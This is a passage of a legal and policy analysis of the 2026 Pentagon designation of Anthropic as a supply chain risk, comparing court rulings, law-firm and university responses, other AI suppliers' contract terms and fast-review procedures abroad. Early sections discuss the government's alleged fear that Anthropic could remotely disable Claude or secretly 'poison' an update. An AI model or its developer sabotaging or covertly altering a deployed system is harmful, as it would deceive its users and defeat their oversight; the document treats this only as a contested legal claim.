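- In his memorandum, Michael warned mainly that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He also mentioned that the company could slip hidden changes into a new version.
- In a sworn declaration of March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation.
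- In another declaration a week later, he dropped the remote shut-off and discussed only the risk in new versions.
- By the summer the government's lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly corrupt an update, and wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

Anthropic had shown in the meantime that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon was running it. Judge Lin treated the government's change of reasons as one of several signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, the Pentagon later said the designation had never depended on a particular view of what Anthropic could do after deployment. Anthropic replied that if officials had known this from the start, their decision was even harder to justify.

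The government has a reasonable answer to the charge that it invented a new reason. Michael's memorandum had mentioned hidden changes by the supplier, so the government's lawyers were turning a secondary concern into their main argument. A court can uphold a decision when one of the agency's reasons fails, if it is sure the agency would have made the same decision for its other reasons. The difference between the two risks also seemed unimportant to some judges. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas as saying at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May that it didn't really matter whether the danger lay in the current model or in the one the Pentagon would need three months later.

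The government now argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin pointed out that if that was the real danger, accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have removed it. Yet Hegseth had told the company that accepting them would prevent the designation.

The same difficulty affects the "very close" email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Judge Lin thought it inconsistent with a sincere belief that Anthropic was a hostile company. A possible defense is that Michael saw Anthropic's refusal of his terms as the danger, which a signed contract would have removed. That defense doesn't work if the danger was poisoned updates, because a contract wouldn't stop a company willing to sabotage the military.

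The email wasn't in the administrative record. Judge Lin admitted it under an exception for bad faith, much like the one in *Overton Park*, after finding strong signs of pretext in the record itself. She also wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without the email, which makes her ruling harder to overturn for considering it.

Anthropic's case differs from the census case in a way that favors the government. Ross concealed why he wanted the citizenship question, whereas Hegseth complained openly on X that Anthropic was refusing his terms and trying to gain a veto over military operations, and Michael repeated the complaint in his memorandum. But section 3252 required a risk of the kind posed by backdoors or sabotage, and neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentioned one. The government raised such a risk only after the announcement, in Michael's memorandum.

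### A hearing after the decision

The D.C. Circuit majority considered a different complaint about lateness when it reviewed the section 4713 exclusion. Hegseth had used the statute's exception for urgent cases to exclude Anthropic without advance notice. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its October petition, described his justification for this as "a single conclusory sentence". The majority held that even if he was wrong to skip the notice, the mistake was harmless.

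Courts generally don't cancel a decision over a mistake that made no difference. The APA requires judges to take account of this, and in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a veterans' benefits case, the Supreme Court held that the challenger usually has to show that the mistake did harm. The majority in Anthropic's case found that the company couldn't. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had answered them, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. Because the company had already "mounted a failed challenge", in the words of the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny, an earlier chance to object would have gained it nothing.

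There is a good practical argument for this, because if the judges had canceled the exclusion for lack of notice, Hegseth could have read the same objections again and given the same answer. Supreme Court justices warned in a 1969 labor case against turning judicial review into a "ping-pong game" between courts and agencies. Congress also wrote delayed notice into section 4713, so it evidently thought a hearing afterward could sometimes be enough. The Pentagon handed over its documents 16 days after the decision, which is fast compared with many agencies. The D.C. Circuit majority answered the due process claim similarly, saying that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair opportunity to respond.

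The later hearing may not have been a real one, which weakens the argument. Hegseth had already told the public that his decision was final, and his lawyers had defended it in two courts for almost three months. Changing his mind at that point would be much harder than if he hadn't yet decided, which is the main reason for holding hearings beforehand. In a 1980 case about clean-air rules, the D.C. Circuit itself refused to treat comments invited after a rule had taken effect as a substitute for comments before it.

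Anthropic also denied that it had asked for a hearing of this kind. It said its April 17 letter to the Pentagon asked Hegseth to withdraw the designation and told him about evidence already before the court, but didn't start a formal reconsideration, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026). Hegseth's refusal, which helped make the missing notice harmless, came 15 days after the judges had heard oral argument. The government then urged the court to decide the case, partly because Hegseth had now acted on the request, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026). Anthropic agreed that the court should go ahead, but complained that the government should have reported the refusal sooner, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals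 court told* (2026).

This result fits awkwardly with *Chenery*. A court is supposed to ignore reasons an agency thinks of later, but the majority let a later hearing make up for one the agency may have owed the company at the start. The two rules can coexist because a late hearing doesn't add a new reason for the decision. But the effect on the company is much the same, since an agency can fix its mistake during the lawsuit while the exclusion stays in force.

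Judge Lin used a stricter test. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a procedural mistake is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the result. The government argued that nobody could doubt Hegseth's commitment to his decision, but she replied that he might have changed his mind if he had known more. Accepting the government's argument would also reward stubborn officials, because a hearing would matter less the more firmly they had made up their minds.

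The two courts were partly discussing different mistakes, so their rulings on those mistakes are compatible. In the California case, the Pentagon had skipped steps that it never completed, including a discussion of less intrusive measures and a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. In the Washington case, the missing step was notice, which the Pentagon eventually gave.

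The courts are harder to reconcile on due process. Judge Lin held that the Pentagon had shown no urgent reason to act before hearing from an American company, especially since the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude. She relied on the August ruling for Hesai, in which the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to treat the lack of a hearing as harmless. The majority in the Anthropic case could point out that Hesai never got to answer the evidence before its second listing became final, while Anthropic at least got to answer afterward. Anthropic complains in its petition that it has received less protection than foreign groups the government accuses of terrorism.

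### What each ruling would let an agency do

Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, an agency could announce on a Friday that it is excluding an AI company, write its memorandum on Monday and declare the matter urgent. It could send the company the documents two weeks later and reject the company's objections in the third month. The exclusion would apply the whole time, and the lack of notice would probably not be enough to overturn it. The agency would still need a statute as broad as section 4713 and a memorandum with a reason that the judges accept.

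A company in this situation is better off answering the documents, because its answer puts its evidence into the record. The agency can reject the answer and argue that the earlier lack of notice did no harm, but if the company stays silent, the agency can argue that it had nothing useful to say. The company should write its answer for a judge as much as for the agency.

Under Judge Lin's approach, the agency would have to do its analysis before it decided. She didn't set a minimum time, and she accepted that officials may act first in a genuine emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. But a cautious agency would probably take several weeks to get the risk assessment from the right official, compare milder measures in writing, and let the company respond. Six weeks of preparation would be longer than the 27 days Anthropic waited for its injunction. A company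 could use those six weeks to reassure customers and prepare a lawsuit before it lost any business.

This approach puts the military at risk when the danger is real but hard to document. An official may have good grounds to distrust a supplier long before he can prove anything, and six more weeks with a compromised system could be disastrous. Judge Lin's exception for emergencies would cover some of these cases, but a cautious official couldn't be sure in advance that a judge would apply it.

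Her approach also has an unhelpful side effect for companies. Much of her evidence of pretext came from officials who posted first and wrote the paperwork afterward. A more careful administration could spend six weeks building a file before announcing anything, which would give the company more warning but make the real motive much harder to prove.

### What happens after an agency loses

The best-known evidence on whether winning in court changes what an agency does comes from *To the Chevron Station* (1990), by the law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott. The paper followed cases that federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies and found that the challengers ended up with a major change in the agency's position about 40 percent of the time.

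A lasting victory is fairly unlikely because a company must first win in court and then get a major change in the agency's decision. A company with a 60 percent chance of winning a remand, and then a 40 percent chance of a major change, has a 24 percent chance of getting both. This figure is only a rough guide, because Schuck and Elliott's cases are about 40 years old and cover many kinds of agency decisions, few of which resembled the exclusion of a military supplier.

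William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) examined regulations that the D.C. Circuit had sent back between 1985 and 1995 because the agency's reasoning was inadequate. It found that agencies still achieved their policy goals in about 80 percent of cases. An agency can make a major change to a rule and still get most of what it wanted, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. For example, the Pentagon might narrow an AI company's exclusion to weapons systems. The company would recover some customers but would still be excluded from the work that the dispute was about.

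Much also depends on whether the judge cancels the decision or leaves it in force while the agency tries again. Courts usually consider how serious the mistake was and how much disruption canceling the decision would cause. Stephanie Tatham studied the second option, called remand without vacatur, for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. She found dozens of examples in the D.C. Circuit. In 2013, the conference accepted that the remedy can be appropriate and advised judges to say clearly when they are using it and why.

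Courts sometimes leave a flawed decision in place while the agency repairs it. Supporters argue that this avoids needless upheaval when the agency will probably be able to make the repair. Critics reply that it removes most of the pressure on the agency to do so. In 2008, for example, the D.C. Circuit found serious flaws in a federal rule on air pollution that crosses state lines, but left the rule in place because canceling it would have made the air dirtier. The replacement took effect in 2015.

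Two rulings about an Iranian opposition group show how widely results can vary in national security cases. The State Department had listed the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran as a terrorist organization. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the department should have given the group notice and a chance to respond, but left the listing in force. The department heard the group's objections and kept it on the list. In 2010 the court again found that the department hadn't let the group answer the unclassified evidence in time, and left the listing in force. Almost two years later the department still hadn't made a new decision. The court then gave it four months to decide, and it removed the group from the list in September 2012, more than two years after the 2010 ruling.

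The government asked Judge Lin for the same remedy in August. She refused because she had found that the designation went beyond what section 3252 allows, while in the Iranian cases and Hesai's the agency had only made procedural mistakes. The government also couldn't show that cancelling the designation would do any harm, since her injunction had blocked it for five months. The early injunction therefore helped Anthropic again at the end of the case, by giving it evidence that a company without one would have lacked.

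The reason for a victory matters just as much in Anthropic's request for a rehearing. If the full D.C. Circuit found only that Hegseth should have given notice first, it might well leave the exclusion in force while he reconsidered the company's objections, which he has already rejected once. If it adopted Judge Henderson's narrower reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon couldn't justify an exclusion based on limits that Anthropic had openly put in its contracts, even with better paperwork. It would need evidence of deliberate deception or a new law from Congress.

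## What companies do while they wait

In the spring of 2025, President Trump issued or threatened similar orders against a group of large law firms. Four firms sued and nine made deals with him. They all had much the same legal claim, so comparing them helps show why some organizations fight and others give in. A year later, the AI companies that supply the Pentagon had to choose between insisting on their own limits and accepting Secretary Hegseth's terms.

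### The four firms that sued

On March 6, 2025, Trump issued an order against the law firm Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the order accused the firm of "dishonest and dangerous" legal work and of discrimination through its diversity programs. It sought to suspend the firm's security clearances and federal contracts, restricted its lawyers' access to government buildings, and made federal contractors disclose any business they did with it. The disclosure rule probably threatened the firm most, because its 15 largest clients, which supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue, all held or sought government work.

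The table shows how long each of the four firms waited, with the number of days since the order against it in brackets.

| Firm | Order in 2025 | Lawsuit | First relief | District court judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | March 6 | March 11 (5) | March 12 (6) | May 2 (57) |
| Jenner & Block | March 25 | March 28 (3) | March 28 (3) | May 23 (59) |
| WilmerHale | March 27 | March 28 (1) | March 28 (1) | May 27 (61) |
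| Susman Godfrey | April 9 | April 11 (2) | April 15 (6) | June 27 (79) |

All four law firms got emergency relief within a week of the orders against them, whereas Anthropic waited 27 days. Law firms can prepare a case quickly, and the judges had no military operation to worry about. The orders also stated their motives, so the judges needed little other evidence of why Trump had acted.

Judge Beryl Howell's first ruling for Perkins Coie covered contracts, hiring and access to buildings, but not security clearances. Her final judgment blocked the whole executive order, though on May 20 she confirmed that the judgment protected only Perkins Coie. Other firms gained a helpful precedent, but they would have had to sue to get their own injunctions.

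The appeals have been much slower. The government appealed the Perkins Coie ruling on June 30, 2025, and a government shutdown that autumn delayed the case. On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals, but it changed its mind the next day without explanation, and the court let the appeals continue. The International Bar Association's *US presidency* quotes Lauren Stiller Rikleen, who directs a lawyers' group that supports the firms, as saying that Trump's history in litigation is "to use time to his advantage". The D.C. Circuit heard argument on May 14, 2026, 434 days after the order against Perkins Coie, and the case was still open in late July.

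The government's best argument concerns the law firms' security clearances. The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that courts should be very reluctant to second-guess the executive about who may see secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* reports that the Justice Department planned to argue that the president has constitutional authority to take the clearances away. The department made little progress at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026). Even if it wins on clearances, the parts of the orders that frightened clients could remain blocked.

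### The nine firms that settled

Paul Weiss was the only one of the nine that had received an order. Trump issued it on March 14, 2025, and agreed to withdraw it six days later. In return, the firm promised an outside review of its hiring and $40 million in free legal work for causes it shared with the administration, such as helping veterans.

The other eight firms made deals to avoid an order. Skadden, Willkie, Milbank and Cadwalader promised $100 million each. Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman promised $125 million each. The nine pledges add up to $940 million, the total given in *Targeting of law firms and lawyers under the second Trump administration*. As part of the deals, a federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law also dropped its inquiries into diversity programs at several of the firms.

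Little was known about the firms' work for more than a year, until a lawyer for Kirkland disclosed in November 2026 that the firm had given the administration nearly $12 million in free legal services, according to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million* (2026). The work took more than 6,400 hours, and the agencies it helped included the Commerce and Defense Departments. Marc Elias's *Big Law sold out to save itself* adds that Kirkland estimated another $18.7 million of work for outside clients in causes that Trump had listed. Elias is a Democratic election lawyer and a harsh critic of the deals, but he takes these figures from news reports. After 19 months, the two amounts total about a quarter of Kirkland's pledge.

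Settling didn't end the firms' trouble with the government. In July 2026 the Justice Department was demanding their communications about the deals and testimony from their leaders, according to Law360's *DOJ Unveils Law Firm Subpoenas In ABA Docs Bid Fight*. The subpoenas came up in the government's legal fight with the American Bar Association. Trump has also kept asking for free work, but he failed to get it from a major firm for the defense of his building projects in Washington, Scripps News' *Trump unsuccessfully pressured law firms to work for free on his DC* (2026) reports.

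The evidence on whether the firms that settled lost more business than the others is mostly anecdotal. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that legal chiefs at 11 companies were moving work away from firms that had settled, or were planning to move it. Microsoft moved a case from Simpson Thacher to Jenner & Block, and several leading partners left Paul Weiss to start their own firm. But Masnick (2026), in *paul weiss*, reports that David Lat, who writes about the legal industry, thought the settling firms hadn't done so badly. Simply comparing revenue wouldn't answer the question, because most of the firms that settled specialize in large corporate deals, and their income depends heavily on how many mergers happen each year.

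The orders may also have made it harder to find a lawyer. Law360's *How Nonprofits Are Adjusting To A New Pro Bono Landscape* reports that some large firms avoid cases against the federal government, so legal charities rely more on small firms and their own staff. Anthropic was able to hire WilmerHale, one of the four firms that had sued over the orders. A startup facing a similar ban might spend some of its first weeks looking for a firm to take the case.

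### Harvard and Columbia

Two universities that lost federal research money in 2025 responded in opposite ways but waited about equally long. The government canceled $400 million in grants and contracts to Columbia on March 7, accusing it of failing to protect Jewish students. Columbia accepted many of the government's demands two weeks later, but most of the money stayed frozen. On July 23, 138 days after the cancellation, Columbia agreed to pay $221 million and accept an outside monitor, and the government agreed to restore most of the grants.

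Harvard rejected a broader set of demands on April 14, and the government froze more than $2 billion in funding the same day. Harvard sued a week later, seeking a quick final judgment instead of a preliminary injunction. It won that judgment on September 3, 142 days after the freeze. The government appealed in December.

By settling, Columbia got its money only slightly sooner than Harvard did. Settling also gave it more certainty, since Harvard could have lost and still faces the appeal. Harvard could better afford to wait, because its endowment was more than three times as large as Columbia's and it put $250 million of its own money into the affected research.

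Harvard got a court order much faster when the harm was immediate. The government barred it from enrolling foreign students on May 22, Harvard sued the next morning, and a judge suspended the ban within hours.

### What the other AI suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January 9 policy gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. That period ended in early July, before either court had issued a final decision in Anthropic's cases. The largest suppliers had accepted versions of the language well before the deadline.

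| Supplier | Date in 2026 | Days from the Anthropic ban | Use it accepted | Limits it announced or that reporters described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | February 23 | 4 before | All lawful use | None |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended March 2 | 0 and 3 after | All lawful purposes | Mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes automated decisions |
| Google | About April 28 | 60 after | Any lawful government purpose | Wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight |
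| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and others | May 1 | 63 after | Lawful operational use | None in the Pentagon's announcement |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed first. Axios reported its deal to supply the Grok model for classified systems on the day before Hegseth met Dario Amodei.

OpenAI announced its agreement late on the day of the ban. It said that the military needs strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting it, and that the company wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and AI developers. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. After criticism from users and staff, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

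OpenAI's published limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, while Anthropic's limit applied whether or not the law required it. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by changing its own policy. Critics doubt that the published text achieves this.

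OpenAI's technical arrangements may protect its limits better than the contract does. The company supplies the model only through the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters and involves security-cleared employees in the work. A model that runs only in the cloud is harder to build into a weapon that has to work without a connection. But these controls might not survive another dispute, because they could count as a supply chain risk under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling.

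The technology news site The Information reported the terms of Google's contract. The contract reportedly says the system isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That wording gives Google little to enforce because it only describes intended use. The contract also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters on request. Google said it wanted to support national security and still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper oversight.

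The court rulings for Anthropic didn't strengthen these contracts. Google signed 33 days after Judge Lin's injunction, which didn't affect Hegseth's January policy. Her final ruling in August didn't reopen any agreement. A supplier that gave up a limit in April would have to negotiate for it again while competing with several companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Even if Anthropic won completely in Washington, it would still be competing against products with fewer restrictions.

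The agreements also can't show how much the pressure changed each company's behavior. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, under President Biden. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance in February 2025. Both companies had therefore been moving toward military work long before Hegseth threatened Anthropic.

### Caution among other companies

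Contractors that used Claude in their own products had less choice. A Pentagon memorandum gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied. In practice, officials wanted them to start within days or weeks, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), an outside brief from four technology trade associations in the Washington case.

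The hardest task was finding where Claude had been used. Programmers use it to write and test software, and a company often can't tell afterward which code came from it. The associations wrote that some members would need at least six months of development and retraining to replace Claude with the same level of security. Members also didn't know whether a cloud company with military contracts could still offer Claude to customers with no connection to the government.

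Parts of this account warrant caution, because the associations wanted Anthropic to win and a brief is legal argument, not sworn testimony. They named no affected member and gave no cost figures, so outsiders can't check how common the problems were. Their description of the rules is more reliable, because it rests on the Pentagon's memorandum and published contract clauses. Members may have stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, but trade associations also often speak for companies that don't want publicity.

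The brief also predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk. Nine days after the associations filed it, the Pentagon announced its May 1 agreements with several of the country's largest technology companies, so those companies still wanted the work. Smaller suppliers may have decided differently, and the larger ones may have become more cautious about what limits they ask for, which a count of signed contracts wouldn't show.

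Employees were more willing than their companies to take a public position. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities on March 13, according to the D.C. Circuit's docket. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had supported Anthropic in a similar brief in California. They argued that punishing one developer would discourage others from discussing AI's risks openly, and that contractual and technical limits matter because the law on these uses is incomplete.

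The employees' statement is more believable than one from Anthropic's business partners, because the employees risked annoying their employers and a victory for Anthropic would have helped a competitor. But people who sign such a brief aren't a random sample of AI researchers, and they don't decide which contracts their companies sign, as Google showed six weeks later. Microsoft went further than most companies by supporting Anthropic in California under its own name. That didn't commit Microsoft to insisting on the same limits itself, and it was among the suppliers in the May 1 announcement.

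Share prices measure investors' fears more objectively, but the studies are not closely comparable to this dispute. The finance researchers Jeffery Born, David Myers and William Clark examined Trump's tweets about ten public companies between his election in 2016 and his inauguration. Prices moved in the direction of his comments that day, but within five trading days the effect was not statistically detectable. A tweet with no penalty attached is much less serious than a ban. Xiaomi's shares fell by about 10 percent after the Pentagon listed it in January 2021 and rose sharply when it won its injunction, which suggests that investors valued temporary relief, at least for a restriction aimed at investment. Anthropic was privately held in February 2026, so it had no daily share price from which to measure investors' reaction to the ban.

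### Why companies gave in

Slow emergency relief can't explain most of the law firms' deals. Perkins Coie won a temporary restraining order within a day of suing, and Paul Weiss settled eight days later. By April 11, when the last five firms settled, judges had granted emergency relief to all three firms that had requested it earlier. A fourth request, which Susman Godfrey filed that day, was still pending.

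Paul Weiss's chair gave the firm's lawyers a different explanation. The firm had prepared a lawsuit, but its leaders concluded that even winning wouldn't keep clients who thought the administration was hostile to the firm. Competitors were already trying to take its clients and partners. Free Speech For People (2025), an advocacy group that sought an investigation of the deals in Pennsylvania, cites the chair's statement that the order could easily have destroyed the firm. He was defending an unpopular decision and so had reason to exaggerate the danger. But if he was right, the hold-out model described earlier is too optimistic, because it assumes the losses stop once a company wins interim relief.

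The wait for a final ruling may have mattered more. A client planning a year-long merger needs to know that its law firm can deal with the government throughout, and a temporary order can't guarantee that. The long appeals have made this worry look reasonable, though the four firms that sued have kept their victories so far.

Fear of losing in court is a weak explanation for the later deals, because the first suits were going well. It is more plausible for Paul Weiss, which had only one early ruling to rely on. The firms also couldn't be sure how appeals judges would treat security clearances. But the eight firms that settled before receiving an order had a different legal problem, because they had only a threat to challenge.

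The firms' type of business explains more, though not everything. Most of the nine depend heavily on corporate deals that need approval from federal agencies, whereas Susman Godfrey does only litigation. WilmerHale fits this pattern less well, because it represents many clients before federal agencies and still sued the day after its order. Thirteen firms are also too few to separate the effect of their business from that of their leaders' personalities. Still, firms with nearly the same legal claim made opposite choices, so the strength of the claim alone didn't determine their choices.

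Some firms may have settled because they didn't object to the terms. *BigLaw Firms Insist Trump Deals Are Legal, Don't Alter Values* (Karp, 2025) reports that all nine defended the deals to Congress as lawful in May 2025. That October, Kirkland & Ellis (2025) wrote to lawmakers that it remained "comfortable with the Agreement" and could still turn down any matter. But the lawmakers had questioned whether the firm could legally work for agencies without pay, so it had a strong reason not to describe the deal as forced. In November 2026 the same lawmakers called the work coerced (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *After One Law Firm Reveals Being Coerced into Providing $11.8 Million*, 2026), but they had political reasons to use that word. The lawsuit Paul Weiss prepared but didn't use is better evidence than either statement, because a firm that simply agreed with the government wouldn't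 have prepared one.

Among the AI suppliers, xAI agreed before the government had punished anyone, and OpenAI agreed before any court had a case to decide, so neither had been waiting for a ruling. They may have wanted the business, shared the Pentagon's view or feared what would happen if they refused. Altman publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic, so OpenAI, at least, disagreed with part of what the government did.

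Google is the most informative case because it signed after both of the early rulings. If it had feared only an unlawful punishment, Judge Lin's injunction should have made it more willing to demand firm limits, but its contract reportedly contained weak ones. Google could have concluded that courts wouldn't protect it, because the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion 20 days before Google signed. It is at least as likely that Google wanted the business, since it had already dropped its weapons pledge.

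The speed of the courts probably mattered most to the contractors that used Claude. They had no dispute with the Pentagon over its terms, and many wanted to keep the product. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled in September, a contractor that had spent six months rebuilding its software would have had little reason to switch back even if Anthropic had won.

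## Faster checks than ordinary litigation

A court ruling after six months does little to help a company whose customers have already replaced its product. Some existing procedures stop the government within days or settle a dispute within weeks, and Congress could adapt them for AI suppliers. The examples with the longest records come from federal contracting, French and German administrative law, and the British building industry.

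### Bid protests in the United States

A company that thinks a federal agency broke the rules in awarding a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Under a 1984 law, a prompt protest automatically bars the agency from awarding the contract or, if it already has, requires it to tell the winner to stop work. To get the pause after an award, the company must protest within ten days of the award or five days of its debriefing, when the agency explains why its bid lost. GAO then has 100 days to decide.

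The agency can override the pause if a senior contracting official finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances do not permit waiting for GAO's decision. After an award, the official can instead find that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States. The company can challenge an override in the Court of Federal Claims.

In the year to September 30, 2025, GAO received 1,688 cases and decided every protest on time (GAO 2025). It upheld 53 (14 percent) of the 380 protests it decided on the merits. But agencies often correct a mistake before GAO rules, and protesters got some relief in 52 percent of cases. That figure has stayed between 48 and 57 percent for five years.

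One case that year shows how much the pause matters. The Air Force asked for portable satellite terminals that already held a required certificate, then chose one that didn't have it yet. The losing bidder, ATP Gov, protested too late to get the pause, so the winner kept working while GAO considered the case. GAO ruled for ATP in December 2024, but its decisions are only recommendations. The Air Force refused to reopen the competition, saying the delay would have unacceptable effects on national security.

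The Air Force had a reasonable point about cost, because ATP's bid was $120 million higher than the winner's. GAO answered that ATP would have offered a better terminal if the Air Force had described what it really wanted, and that the Air Force had made the problem worse by letting the work continue. Although ATP won its case, it had no chance of getting the contract.

To discourage frivolous cases, the defense authorization act for 2026 makes bid protests riskier by requiring some unsuccessful protesters to pay a penalty. Three lawyers at Covington & Burling, a firm that represents contractors, argue in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) that the number of protests was already falling.

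GAO couldn't have helped Anthropic, because it reviews how agencies award contracts, not their decisions to end one or to name a supplier a security risk. But its record shows that an automatic pause with a written override can work in a system that handles more than a thousand cases a year, many about military equipment.

### A French judge in 48 hours

In France, a person or company can ask an administrative judge to protect a basic freedom under a procedure called *référé-liberté*, which took effect in 2001. The applicant has to show that a public authority is violating the freedom in a serious and clearly unlawful way, and that the matter needs a decision almost at once. The judge has 48 hours to rule and can order almost any measure that would protect the freedom. On appeal, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, also has 48 hours.

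In August 2016, the Conseil d'État suspended a Riviera town's ban on full-body swimsuits at its beaches, three weeks after the mayor issued it and four days after a lower court upheld it. Most of the delay came before the appeal. Similarly, several of the companies on the Pentagon's lists spent more time preparing to sue than waiting for a judge.

A court that rules quickly can still refuse to intervene. The French government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during riots in May 2024, and a digital rights group and others asked the Conseil d'État to lift the block. It refused on May 23 because the challengers hadn't shown enough urgency. The government ended the block the following week, and in April 2025 the court ruled that the block had been unlawful. The 48-hour procedure helped the users who lost access no more than Legion's suit over Fable 5 helped Legion.

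Unlike most American suits against agencies, a *référé-liberté* doesn't require a formal decision. In 2012 the Conseil d'État used it to make prison officials in Marseille deal with a rat infestation, even though the infestation didn't result from an official order. French courts also treat the freedom to run a business as a basic freedom, so a company could in principle use the procedure against officials who were frightening away its customers. It would still have to prove what the officials had said, and 48 hours leaves little time to find witnesses.

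Secret evidence is hard to handle at this speed. During the state of emergency after the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, French judges accepted unsigned summaries from the intelligence services as evidence, as long as the person accused could see and answer them. That person could contest the conclusions but often couldn't tell where they came from.

### The German pause

Section 80 of Germany's administrative court code suspends many official orders as soon as someone files a formal objection or a lawsuit against them. The suspension usually lasts until the dispute is over. Exceptions include taxes, urgent police orders and other cases listed by statute. Officials can also order immediate enforcement, but they normally have to explain in writing why this particular order can't wait. A court can then restore the suspension.

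Exceptions to automatic suspension can remove most of its benefit. On July 16, 2024, Germany's interior ministry banned the far-right magazine *Compact* with immediate effect. The Federal Administrative Court suspended most of the ban on August 14, 29 days later, and canceled it in June 2025. *Compact* waited two days longer for its first relief than Anthropic did, even though suspension is supposed to be the rule in Germany. In the disputes that matter most, an automatic pause helps only if a court must also quickly review the government's decision to override it.

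Neither the French nor the German procedure would help a supplier that only wanted a defense ministry to accept its terms. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for defense. A European AI company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

### Building disputes in Britain

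Britain's procedure deals with construction contracts. In the 1990s, many small building firms went bankrupt while waiting for a court to decide what a larger company owed them. A 1996 act therefore gave each side of a contract the right to take a dispute to an adjudicator, usually an engineer, surveyor or lawyer, at any time. The adjudicator has 28 days to decide, or 42 if the side that brought the dispute agrees. Both sides must obey the decision until a court or arbitrator replaces it, and most never take the dispute further. Adjudicators now receive roughly 2,000 disputes a year.

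British courts enforce these decisions even when they contain mistakes. In a case from 2000, an adjudicator miscalculated and found that a company owed money when it was actually owed money, and the Court of Appeal still treated the decision as valid. The judges reasoned that Parliament had chosen speed over accuracy because the loser could get the money back later.

That reasoning doesn't fit a dispute over surveillance or weapons as well as it fits a late payment. If an adjudicator wrongly let the Pentagon use Claude to track Americans for a year, no later judgment could undo the tracking, and a wrong decision for the company might leave a military unit without a tool during a battle. But the act applies to the government's own building contracts, and ministries have accepted decisions by outside adjudicators for almost 30 years.

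### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress responded to the Anthropic dispute within days. On March 4, 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act. It would have barred agencies from blacklisting a company for refusing to let them use a high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

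The committee's Republican chairman, French Hill, worried about "undercutting all government authority" and said that the government will always buy some things for uses that somebody dislikes. He is right, but the amendment wouldn't have prevented such purchases. In his speech (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture*, 2026), Liccardo accepted that the Pentagon may ignore a company's advice or choose a competitor, and objected only to punishing the company as well.

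Representative George Whitesides, another California Democrat, wrote a more detailed proposal for the annual defense bill. The House Armed Services Committee (2026) published its text among the amendments for its session of June 4. It would rewrite section 3252 so that, before excluding an American supplier, the head of the department would have to:

- get a written recommendation from procurement officials, including the chief acquisition officer;
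- record the evidence of a risk and explain why other options wouldn't work;
- tell the company that he is considering exclusion, with an unclassified summary of the reasons;
- give it 30 days to answer; and
- assure Congress that he isn't acting for a forbidden reason.

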